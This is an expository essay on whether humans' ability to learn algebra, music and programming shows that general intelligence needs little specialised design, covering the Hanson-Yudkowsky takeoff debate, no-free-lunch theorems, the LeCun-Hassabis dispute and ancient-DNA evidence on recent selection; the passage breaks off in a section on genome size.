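# Does human skill in mathematics, music and programming show that general intelligence needs no specialised design?

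## The argument, the reply and the terms they use

People can learn algebra, the violin and computer programming, although the human brain reached roughly its present form tens of thousands of years before any of them existed. Algebra as a separate subject is about 1,200 years old, the violin is about 500, and the first widely used programming languages date from the 1950s. Some biologists, economists and AI researchers infer from this that human intelligence comes from a general learning mechanism with little *specialised design*, meaning structure in a learner that exists because it helps with one particular kind of task. Others answer that the skills come mainly from knowledge and practices that earlier generations built up and passed on. The dispute matters for forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual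 work, because the two sides expect very different speeds of progress once AGI is close.

Masako Wakamiya, a retired bank employee from Japan, is one example. BuzzFeed News' *Meet The 82-Year-Old App Developer Who Says Life Gets Better With Age* reported in 2017 that she was 82 and had started learning the programming language Swift earlier that year. Apple had introduced Swift only in 2014. Refinery29 (2017) reported that she learned the basics from a book and later hired a teacher. In an article from the Government of Japan, she recalls struggling with programming languages and English, and asking many people for advice over the internet. After about five months, she had finished a game in which players arrange the dolls of a Japanese festival in the correct order on a stepped stand.

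One side of the dispute starts from the fact that natural selection cannot have shaped the learner's brain for writing Swift, since none of her ancestors wrote it. The other side points to the book, the teacher and the online advisers that helped her, and to the language itself, which Apple's engineers designed partly with beginners in mind.

### The versatility argument

The inference from people's success at such skills to a general mechanism with little specialised design is the *versatility argument*. Spelled out, it has six steps:

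1. People master skills that were absent from the environments in which the human brain evolved.
2. There was no time for genes to adapt to these skills.
3. So the brain has no parts designed for them.
4. So the mechanism that learns them is general.
5. So that mechanism may be simple to specify.
6. So AI may improve abruptly once researchers find such a mechanism.

The first three steps concern evolutionary history. An *adaptation* is a trait that exists because natural selection favoured what it does. A trait can be useful without being an adaptation. Noses, for example, hold up spectacles but did not evolve to do so. According to step 3, the ability to program in Swift is also useful but not an adaptation.

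Step 4 is an inference to the best explanation. If people can learn algebra, the violin and programming in Swift without having a part of the brain designed for any of them, a single mechanism behind all that learning is a simple explanation. Alternatively, many narrower abilities, such as tracking objects, parsing speech, planning movements and guessing what a teacher means, might combine in a different way for each new skill. "General" also can't mean good at every conceivable problem, because the no-free-lunch theorem rules that out for any learner.

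Step 5 infers how long a mechanism's description is from how much the mechanism can do. A mechanism that handles many tasks without a separate part for each needs no entry for each task in its blueprint, so the blueprint could be short, but it could also be long. For example, a computer's operating system runs almost any program written for it, yet specifying one takes many millions of lines of code.

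The last step adds the premise that if only a few ideas make up the mechanism, researchers need few discoveries to reach it, and each discovery improves performance on everything at once. This is plausible but far from guaranteed, because a simple mechanism can be hard to find and can need years of computing and data to produce a competent system.

### Three readings of "no specialised design"

Much of the argument's force comes from the ambiguity of "no specialised design". The phrase can mean that no part of the brain evolved because it helped with these particular skills. It can also mean that the brain has no specialised parts at all, only uniform learning machinery that experience shapes. A third meaning is that a short overall specification is enough to build the learner, whatever parts the brain has.

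One of these claims can be true while another is false. No part of the human hand evolved for the violin, yet the hand is highly specialised for gripping and manipulating, and violinists depend on those specialisations. A table of a million random digits has no specialised parts, but no description of it is much shorter than the table itself. Conversely, a brief learning rule can produce a very elaborate system. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) records a meeting between the grant-making organisation's staff and an economist who doubts that AI will advance suddenly. The staff thought the eventual AI might be quite complicated, but that a relatively small set of learning algorithms or architectures might have produced the complication.

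Steps 1 to 3 support only the claim that the brain has no parts made for these particular skills. Step 4, as many readers will understand it, requires the brain to have few or no specialised parts of any kind, and step 5 requires a short specification. People often treat evidence for the first claim as evidence for the other two. They correctly note that nobody evolved to do category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), then conclude that the brain runs one simple algorithm.

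The modest claim is compatible with opposing theories of mind, so it does little to decide between them. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay in favour of general learning, describes two camps. In the "evolved modularity" camp, much of the mind's machinery is innate, and learning mostly adjusts existing algorithms and fills them with data. In the "universal learner" camp, which the essay calls almost the exact opposite, one learning algorithm accounts for most of what the mind does. Neither theory requires a mental module for programming. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides hold a modular view of the mind while also placing great emphasis on human flexibility, which they call "improvisational intelligence".

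Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist best known for expecting abrupt progress, drew on their work. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) analyses general intelligence as a complex system of interdependent processes, each specialised internally. He took a similar view in a 2011 debate with Hanson, describing human intelligence as several major systems that do particular tasks and cooperate (transcript in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). So proof that the brain contains specialised parts would not refute him, although it would refute a cruder version of the versatility argument.

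### The cultural-content reply

*Cultural content* is the stock of concepts, notations, tools, techniques and teaching methods that people pass on through learning rather than genes. When generations improve it beyond what any one person could invent, the result is *cumulative culture*. The *cultural-content reply* holds that skills such as mathematics and programming come mainly from this stock. *What Makes Us Smart* (2023), a review co-written by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, gives counting systems and fractions as examples of the "thinking tools" that cultural evolution supplies. It extends this claim to people's ideas about what exists and what counts as good evidence.

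Hanson makes a strong version of the reply. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by a group that studies AI forecasting, he said that human mental capacities differ little overall from a chimpanzee's, and that a person without cultural evolution would not do much better than a chimpanzee. In his account, humans became able to watch a neighbour, map the neighbour's actions onto their own bodies and carry them out with fine control, and language helped further. He regards these as modest improvements on abilities that other primates already have. He based this on his reading of the literature on human uniqueness, which is not his field, and he allowed that later findings about primate brains could overturn it.

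The reply is mainly an objection to step 4. It is consistent with steps 1, 2 and 3, but it describes step 1 differently. On this description, Wakamiya mastered techniques that other people had already worked out, simplified and written down for learners. If much of the versatility lies in the content, the learner's own mechanism can be less general than the learner's achievements suggest, because good copying of varied techniques looks from outside like good general reasoning. This also weakens step 6, since an AI with a human-like learning mechanism would still have to acquire the content, and would have to produce more where existing content ran out.

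The objection about culture does not refute step 5, because a mechanism for absorbing what others know might have a very short specification. Hanson rejects step 5 for a different reason. He thinks the brain consists of many modules with different structures, several of which take part in any one task, so improving a single module does little for the whole. The Open Philanthropy notes give this as his main reason for doubting a sudden takeoff and mention culture only at the end. Either objection could be right without the other, since a brain might be one simple learner that owes nearly everything to culture, or a collection of modules that owes rather little to it.

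Defenders of the versatility argument have a good but limited answer. Nobody taught algebra in finished form to the people who invented it, and the ability to absorb content from any field is itself a kind of generality. Yudkowsky pressed this point in the 2011 debate, arguing that for the appeal to content to succeed, "There has to be no master trick to learning or producing content". He offered learning itself and the scientific method as candidates for such tricks. Hanson answered by citing research on technological and economic innovation, which he summarised as showing that the great majority of innovation consists of many small gains. That research addresses how people produce content, but it does much less to explain why they can learn so much of it and chimpanzees so little. To explain that difference, Hanson relies on the small improvements in watching, imitating and speaking. Whether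 those improvements are enough is an empirical question.

### Where the steps come from

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, stated the puzzle behind the argument's first three steps. In an 1869 article he argued that people in societies without writing had brains nearly as large as those of European scholars, and much larger than their way of life seemed to require. Natural selection favours only what is useful at the time, so in his view it could not have produced the surplus. In *Darwinism* (1889) he turned to the mathematical, musical and artistic faculties, which he thought had played no part in the struggle for survival and varied enormously between individuals. Perhaps one person in a hundred had a marked gift for mathematics, whereas a trait built by selection tends to be present in everybody to a similar degree.

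Wallace concluded that a spiritual influence had intervened in human evolution. The versatility argument also starts from his observation, but explains the faculties as by-products of abilities that selection favoured for other reasons.

The modern dispute took shape in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, recalled that in the central exchange he had remarked that humans seemed to have a major improvement in mental architecture over chimpanzees, and Hanson had replied that this looked like a one-time gain from letting knowledge accumulate through culture. Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, said the key issue was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He also suggested that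 only one species took off because culture brings minor benefits until a species has enough support for it, and large ones after that.

The 2016 notes contain the clearest statement of the later steps. In Hanson's summary of the view he opposes, human-level intelligence relies on a relatively small number of algorithms or large-scale features. One new insight could therefore improve AI a great deal and speed up the search for the next, and a small number of insights might enable AI to surpass people in many domains. The notes begin with the premise that the brain is simple, which the versatility argument has to establish. They do not mention people's ability to learn mathematics, music or programming as evidence for it.

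Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, connects the evolutionary observation to the forecast in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He defines general intelligence as "whatever it is that lets human brains do astrophysics, category theory, etc.", and notes that brains evolved under no selection pressure to solve problems in either field. He grants that human brains are not perfectly general, but he is impressed that selection for solving other problems produced abilities that opened up all the sciences at once.

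Bensinger's argument for rapid progress largely does not depend on step 5. He expects AI to pass human scientists immediately or very soon, partly because people have small working memories and many biases, software improves with more computing power, and engineers can optimise a machine directly for mathematics. The last reason uses step 3 in a new way. If evolution never tuned the brain for science, then human scientists are probably far from the best possible, whether or not the brain has a short specification. Showing that the brain is complicated is therefore not enough to answer his argument.

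### Fast and slow takeoff

A *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from about human ability to far beyond it. A *fast takeoff* lasts between hours and months, which is too little time for society to adjust. A *slow takeoff* lasts years or decades and has large effects before it ends.

Other writers divide takeoffs differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. A three-year takeoff is therefore moderate in Bostrom's terms but slow in the two-way division. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critique of the fast scenario, uses "foom" only for a rise from the capability of one person to that of a civilisation in days or hours.

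In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed judging the speed of an AI takeoff by economic output, which avoids having to measure intelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3 percent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest economic expansion on record.

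The speed of AI improvement is also distinct from its locality, meaning how far one project pulls ahead of everyone else. Hanson told the 2011 audience that growth might well become very quick worldwide, and that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether it would start in one place. The term "hard takeoff" in the 2016 notes covers both speed and locality, since it describes a single AI that gains capabilities within weeks or days and obtains a decisive advantage over all other actors. Evidence that AI could improve within months would not by itself show that one project would leave the rest behind, and most of Hanson's objections are to that further claim.

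## What "general" can mean for a learner with limits

Step 4 of the versatility argument is that the mechanism behind human learning is general. The no-free-lunch theorem, first published in versions by David Wolpert in the 1990s, limits how general any learner can be. It applies to a learner that has seen the right answers for some cases and has to guess the rest. If the learner's error on the unseen cases is averaged over all possible patterns of answers, with equal weight for each pattern, the result is the same for every learning algorithm. When each answer is either yes or no, the average error is one half, the same as tossing a coin.

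### Three bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict from earlier days whether today's bowl will be tasty (T) or not (N). Three days allow eight possible histories. The table shows how many wrong predictions two simple rules make in each. Both rules predict T on the first day. After that, "same again" predicts that each day will match the day before, and "switch" predicts the opposite.

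| History | Errors of "same again" | Errors of "switch" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Each rule makes 12 errors in 24 predictions. It makes no errors in one history, one error in each of three histories, two errors in each of another three, and three errors in the last. The same is true of all 128 possible rules for this problem. Whatever has happened so far, half of the histories that remain possible continue with T and half with N, so the record doesn't help predict the next bowl.

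The theorem is harder to accept for data with an obvious pattern than for oatmeal. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18. An unknown function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would say that it turns 0 into 0. But a cubic formula, calculated modulo 19, also fits the three observations, and it turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0, so the preference for 0 comes from the person guessing. Machine-learning researchers use the term *inductive bias* for the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some generalisations from its data over others.

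### A world with regularities

The theorem depends on giving every pattern equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nobody has justified this weighting. They cite Rao and colleagues, who in 1995 described it as the definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) uses the weighting as a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms and does not defend it as a description of the world.

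Real data are much less scattered. In the worst case of a textbook version of the theorem, a learner must see at least half of all possible inputs before it can do well. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that far fewer can be enough if most of the data fall within a small part of the possible range, and that the original theorem then no longer applies.

A regular world does not help all learners equally, however. If good days in a kitchen come in runs, "same again" does better than "switch", but if the cook alternates between two recipes, "switch" does better. Wolpert says an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets, and he insists that merely calling real problems non-uniform gives no reason to choose one algorithm over another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep the part of the theorem that rules out a procedure that works from data alone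 and succeeds wherever any other such procedure would.

A brain that started with no assumptions could not learn algebra or anything else, and evolution could not have produced those assumptions from nothing. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day the creatures face a new test, and only those whose function gives the right output survive. If the original population contained every possible function equally often, only one in nineteen of the creatures that survive three tests will pass the fourth. For selection to produce creatures that generalise, suitable functions must have been more common from the start. Ebtekar and colleagues think that chemistry made these functions more common, because simple arrangements of molecules compute simple functions.

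An inductive bias need not be specialised design, though. Expecting the near future to resemble the recent past helps with food, weather and other people's moods, so this bias doesn't seem specialised for any single task.

### Degrees of generality

Yudkowsky used coin flips to show how one learner can be more general than another in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. Suppose a coin has some fixed chance θ of landing heads, and before the first flip every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, each value of θ gets a weight of θ^M × (1 − θ)^N, the probability with which it would have produced those flips. Averaging θ with these weights gives Laplace's rule of succession:

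P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the formula gives 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails about 0.67.

A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 has its knowledge of the coin built in. If the coin really lands heads 73 percent of the time, this predictor is right from the first flip, while Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred flips to get close. This gives the fixed predictor only a small advantage. If 200 flips produce 146 heads, it will have assigned that exact sequence a probability about 13 times as high as Laplace's rule did. Its disadvantage is far larger if the coin lands heads 7 percent of the time. If 200 flips of that coin produce 14 heads, Laplace's rule will have assigned the sequence a probability more than 10^80 times as high as the fixed predictor did, because the fixed predictor still gives heads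 a probability of 0.73 on every flip.

Laplace's rule is also biased, because it counts heads and tails but ignores their order. After HTHTHT, it gives heads a probability of 4/8, and after a thousand more alternations the answer is still one half. A person notices the alternation and confidently predicts H. If HTTHTTHTT continues, the rule settles at one third for heads, while a person becomes nearly certain about every flip. Noticing such patterns is useful only in a world where they sometimes occur and then continue, as they do in ours.

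Yudkowsky concludes that learners form a rough order, from the fixed predictor through Laplace's rule to a human being. The order is only rough because someone watching a coin without keeping a tally would probably estimate a frequency of 0.73 less accurately than Laplace's rule does. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also treat general intelligence as a matter of degree, but add that it has very many dimensions, one for each kind of goal and environment, and that any single scale would need arbitrary weights. Both views can be right. One learner is clearly more general than another if it can handle nearly everything the other can and much more, but a comparison between a human and a dolphin depends partly on the weights.

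Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is at the far end of Yudkowsky's order. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data, halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length, and predicts with the weighted mixture. If the data are alternating heads and tails, a short program can produce them, and it soon dominates the mixture. On any data, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a rival computable predictor by at most roughly the length of the rival's program. Even this method has an inductive bias, because it favours short programs, and which programs are short depends on the programming language.

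Solomonoff induction also bears on step 5. Its definition fits in a paragraph, so an extremely general learner can have a short specification. But no computer can run it, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop producing output. A working learner has to approximate it with a practical amount of computation, and the definition doesn't determine how long the specification of a good approximation would be.

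### Is human intelligence specialised in being human?

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, had used the no-free-lunch theorem in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Since no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems, he argued, there is no such thing as general intelligence. An octopus has an intelligence specialised for being an octopus, and human intelligence is "specialized in the problem of being human". (He also held that human intelligence resides largely in civilisation rather than in brains, which is a separate argument.)

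Yudkowsky replied that being human is a much broader problem than being an octopus. People have walked on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, and learning from experience still worked there because the Moon obeys the same physical laws. They would fail in a universe where each measurement of an electron's charge was unrelated to the last. The theorem averages over universes of that kind, although nobody has to live in one.

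Chollet's example of an octopus body is harder to dismiss. He doubted that a newborn human brain would learn to control eight arms, because it has built-in expectations of grasping hands, a sucking mouth and eyes on a moving head. Yudkowsky conceded that this might be true and returned to the coin example. The motor cortex, which directs movement, might be like the predictor fixed at 0.73, or like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails entered before the first flip. Both start with a forecast of 0.73, but only Laplace's rule adjusts to new flips, and it does so slowly. If the coin lands heads 7 percent of the time, the forecast is still about 0.13 after a thousand flips and takes about 6,500 to fall to 0.08.

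Specialised design can therefore either help a learner get started or limit what it can learn. An infant who expects hands or faces has some specialised design, but one cannot tell from the expectation alone whether enough contrary experience would override it. Yudkowsky thought the question mattered less than Chollet supposed, because people at a console could use deliberate reasoning to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, as a reason to expect that a machine could learn broader skills without human teaching.

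Two years later Chollet published a more qualified account, which Yampolskiy quotes in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021). Chollet noted that the theorem gives equal weight to all conceivable problems, whereas the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment. He described generality as a spectrum and asked whether human intelligence would extend to every task in that universe or mainly to tasks that matter to people.

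He had evidence for the narrower answer. In one experiment, people had to plan routes through a set of points. They did much worse when the goal changed from the shortest route to the longest, and were outperformed by a simple rule that always goes next to the farthest remaining point. People are also practically unable to handle spaces of four or more dimensions. These findings are better evidence of human narrowness than the theorem is, because they identify particular structures that people miss and simple programs can handle.

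### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had the same argument in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported the exchange. LeCun had said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which people play badly because they cannot hold enough positions in memory to search far ahead.

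LeCun had held this position for years. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called the term AGI a misnomer for the same reason. In 2019 remarks that Yampolskiy quotes, he said the illusion is hard to notice because nobody can imagine tasks outside human comprehension, so people judge their own generality only by tasks they can understand.

Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in the kind of data it learns from, but he thought the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a universal one can carry out any procedure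 that any other computer can.

He also drew the opposite lesson from chess. He was impressed that people had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is a short version of the versatility argument, and it does not depend on Turing machines.

### Computing something and learning it

The Turing-machine claim conflates the ability to follow instructions with the ability to find them. A patient person with a pencil, unlimited paper and written instructions could carry out any computation. So could a cheap processor with unlimited memory, without learning anything. A learner has to find the instructions, using whatever examples and time it has.

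Ebtekar and colleagues raise the same objection to a common explanation of why neural networks work well. Theorems show that these networks can approximate arbitrary functions, but so can histograms. Such a system can represent every wrong continuation of its data as well as the right one, so its success must come from whatever leads it to the right one.

LeCun's 2019 remarks include a thought experiment about this gap. A surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random but fixed order. A computer could undo the shuffle with a list of a million addresses, about 2.5 megabytes of data. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people do, because the connections in the visual cortex are suited to signals in which neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring points of the image. Nobody has tried this, but it illustrates how a task that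 is trivial to compute may be impossible for a particular learner to learn.

Taken literally, Hassabis's claim fails even with unlimited time, memory and data. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the underlying argument in 1963, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short version. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence of 0s and 1s that it never learns to predict. The sequence is built one digit at a time, always using a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of no more than one half. Because the predictor is computable, so is the sequence, and a program written to produce it would predict it perfectly. If brains are computable, the same limit applies to them.

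Putnam's result has the same weakness as the no-free-lunch theorem, because the sequence is constructed to defeat one particular learner, and such sequences seldom occur in nature. Still, it shows that a learner can be "approximately a Turing machine" without being "able to learn anything computable". To defend human generality, Hassabis has to point to what people have learned and how much experience they needed, and his remark about chess and airliners is a start.

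### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the dispute in a position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish two reasons for calling human intelligence general. One is that an educated adult can do many kinds of things, from abstract thinking to fine motor control, and the other is that people can specialise in fields as different as plumbing and advanced mathematics. They reject both as circular, since each defines generality by what humans do and then treats humans as the model of it.

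Its main example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history. Goldfeder and colleagues say he is good at chess only by human standards, since writing a program that plays far better is not especially difficult. This shows how poorly people play chess, but not how many different things they can learn. Someone who reached a modest standard in a thousand unrelated skills would have very general abilities, even if a machine could beat them at every one. The example fits Bensinger's view that human scientists are far from the best possible, but it adds little to the case that human learning is narrow.

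Against Hassabis, the paper argues that finite memory, time and attention limit people to a tiny share of possible problems, and that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions. This is true of every finite system. A function that gives a yes-or-no answer from 30 yes-or-no inputs covers about a billion cases, so recording an arbitrary one takes about a billion bits, and each further input doubles that number. The fraction would be infinitesimal for an octopus, a person or the largest data centre, so it cannot be used to compare them. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes, more usefully, from the no-free-lunch results that any claim to general learning presupposes a structured distribution of tasks. LeCun's side measures people against everything computable, while Hassabis, when he talks about chess and aircraft, measures them against tasks that arise in this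 world.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources favour specialists. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, so a specialist should perform better. This argument assumes that every task needs its own share, but tasks with a common structure can draw on the same learning. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several such tasks together can improve performance, although it can also reduce it when the tasks compete for the system's capacity. The benefit of specialisation therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common, and a theorem about all possible tasks cannot determine that.

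The paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the field's goal in place of AGI. Such a system could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't do. Researchers would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. The paper does not specify what counts as useful.

Goldfeder and colleagues consider generality a myth, but their target is still demanding. A system that could learn to beat people at everything people do would qualify as AGI under most definitions once it had done the learning. Their disagreement with Hassabis is therefore partly about the meaning of "general" and partly about design. They call the brain "a system of systems" and expect fast adaptation to come from a variety of models working together, not from a single architecture.

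### The skills that people chose

LeCun's remark about unimaginable tasks also reveals a weakness in step 1. Algebra, the violin and Python are a biased sample of the skills absent from the ancestral environment, because people invented all three, kept the versions that learners could master and abandoned many others. Makers build violins to fit human arms, for example, with smaller ones for children. Even if human learning were narrow, people could still learn the skills that people have invented, just as another inventive species could learn its own.

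Yampolskiy describes the same selection effect in how people judge intelligence. People rate tasks as easy or hard by how difficult humans find them, and they mostly ignore tasks that no human could master. Intelligence tests include only tasks that humans can perform, because a task that everyone fails can't be used to measure differences between people.

This selection effect weakens the versatility argument without destroying it. It explains why everything on the list is learnable, but not why the list is so long and varied when chimpanzees have produced a very short one. In the sciences, people also don't choose every part of the task. They learned to predict the orbits of the planets and the behaviour of electrons, which nobody had adjusted to suit human learners. There is still some selection, because scientists tend to work on problems that look solvable. *Benign interpolation and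 Occam's razor* (2026) suggests that data may seem simple partly because of the way people classify, collect and assemble them.

Yampolskiy goes further and argues that humans are not general intelligences at all. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that another agent can, which is too strict a standard to be useful. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on several kinds of prediction problem. For every computable learner he considered, another succeeds in all the same cases and in others too, so no learner of that kind could qualify as general. Yampolskiy also suggests that an AI could escape the no-free-lunch theorem by choosing among many algorithms, but a rule for choosing is itself an algorithm, as Wolpert points out in discussing scientists who select their methods by testing them on held-out data.

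Yampolskiy's examples of human blind spots are more persuasive than his definition. Programs have estimated people's age, sex and smoking status from photographs of the retina, reconstructed faces from recordings of speech, and recovered passwords from the sound of typing. Few people would have thought to list these as human limitations before machines succeeded at them. But he picked them because people cannot do them, so his list is as selective as the list of algebra, the violin and Python. We cannot tell from either list what share of useful tasks a person could learn.

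## What the genome could have specified

Step 2 of the versatility argument is that genes had no time to adapt to algebra, the violin or programming. The table shows how many generations have passed since people invented these and two related skills. The count uses 29 years per generation, as does *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026).

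| Skill | Approximate age in years | Generations | Shift in standard deviations, at 0.025 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 5,300 | 183 | 4.6 |
| Decimal numerals with a zero | 1,400 | 48 | 1.2 |
| Algebra as a separate subject | 1,200 | 41 | 1.0 |
| The violin | 500 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Widely used programming languages | 70 | fewer than 3 | less than 0.075 |

The oldest written number signs, on clay tablets from Mesopotamia, are about as old as writing itself. The last column comes from the breeder's equation, which predicts how far selection moves the average of a trait in one generation:

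R = h²S

S is the gap between the average of the whole population and the average of those who become parents, counting each parent once per child. The *heritability*, h², is the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences of the kind parents pass on. R is the resulting change in the average.

Suppose people with a talent for programming had slightly more children than others, giving a selection differential (S) of 0.05 standard deviations, and the heritability of that talent (h²) was 0.5. Average talent would then rise by 0.025 standard deviations per generation, or 0.075 over the three generations since the 1950s. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that is about one point. These values are illustrative, but even selection ten times as strong would not have achieved much in that time.

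For writing, the same calculation gives 4.6 standard deviations, which would be an enormous change, so the dates alone don't rule out a specialised design for the oldest skills. But the calculation assumes that a talent for writing affected how many children people had in every generation since writing was invented, and for most of that time only a small minority could write. If the talent mattered for one person in a hundred, S for the whole population drops to 0.0005, and the total change over 183 generations is less than 0.05 standard deviations.

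Better evidence about reading comes from the many societies that had no writing until the nineteenth or twentieth century. Their children learned to read and do written arithmetic once there were schools. If reading depended on genes that selection had favoured only in literate societies, those children would have failed to learn it.

The breeder's equation also applies only to traits that already vary. A new brain part with many coordinated components would need suitable mutations to arise and then spread, which normally takes far longer than shifting the average of an existing trait.

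### What ancient DNA shows

Human genes continued to change. Akbari and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. For each of about 9.7 million genetic variants, they tested whether the variant became steadily more or less common over time in a way that ancestry did not explain. Such a trend is a sign of *directional selection*, in which a variant spreads or declines because of its effect on survival or reproduction.

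They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of such selection exceeded 99 percent. For example, a variant that is now a major risk factor for coeliac disease rose from almost nothing to about 20 percent in roughly 4,000 years. Selection can therefore change a population noticeably in a few thousand years, and writing has existed for longer than 4,000.

The same team looked at *polygenic scores*, which add up a person's genetic variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with some trait in people alive today. Over 10,000 years, the average score rose by 0.74 standard deviations for performance on intelligence tests, 1.12 for household income and 0.63 for years of schooling.

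These results contradict the claim that nothing relevant to the brain has changed genetically since people began to farm. But they don't suggest that selection built a part of the brain for reading or mathematics. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago, when few people could read, and the trend then fell to around zero. The rise was also slow, since 0.74 over 345 generations is about 0.002 per generation, less than a tenth of the rate in the table.

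The changes also involve very many variants with tiny effects. Akbari and colleagues had to exclude between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome before the signals for the three scores disappeared. The variants with the strongest individual evidence of selection tended to affect blood, immunity and inflammation, and were not unusually likely to affect mental traits. A score for brain volume did not change detectably. This pattern fits slight adjustments to an existing organ better than the addition of a new component.

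It is also unclear what selection was favouring. Nobody took an intelligence test or went to school during most of the period. Many of the variants that raise these scores also lower the risk of traits related to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism and changed the cognitive scores as a side effect. The team tried to separate the cognitive and non-cognitive components of schooling and found no significant difference between them. Selection has lowered the schooling score in Iceland over the past century.

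Differences in ancestry can produce false signals in this kind of research. Before Akbari and colleagues corrected for ancestry, the score for height seemed to have changed, with very high statistical significance. After the correction, they found no significant change. The schooling result held up better. It reappeared when they used weights from studies of East Asians, whose ancestry differences are unrelated to those in the European data. It also reappeared with weights from within-family comparisons, but only weakly, because those studies are small.

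The results describe change over time in one region and do not rank living populations. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026), a newsletter essay, describes how a writer used the 2024 preprint to claim that hunter-gatherers were much less intelligent than farmers. The essay argues in response that family studies and corrections for ancestry weigh heavily against genetic explanations of differences in average test scores between racial groups.

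### Heritable skills that are not adaptations

Studies of twins and families usually find that mathematical and musical abilities are partly heritable. This doesn't show that the abilities evolved, so it doesn't refute step 3. Heritability only measures how much genetic differences contribute to the differences between people in a particular population, not why the genes are there.

Smoking is a clear example. Some genetic variants are more common in smokers, and Akbari and colleagues found that a score based on these variants fell by 0.68 standard deviations over 10,000 years. Tobacco reached Europe only in the sixteenth century, so for most of that time selection must have acted on something else that the variants influence, perhaps a tendency to take risks.

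Genes could affect success at algebra through memory, attention, patience or eyesight. These traits all mattered long before algebra existed, and people differ in them partly for genetic reasons. Skill at algebra would then be heritable without being an adaptation. An adaptation can also have almost no heritability. Hands evolved for grasping, but nearly all differences in how many hands people have come from accidents and disturbed development.

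### 775 megabytes

The size of the genome also limits what evolution could have built in. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair can be recorded as one of four letters, which takes 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

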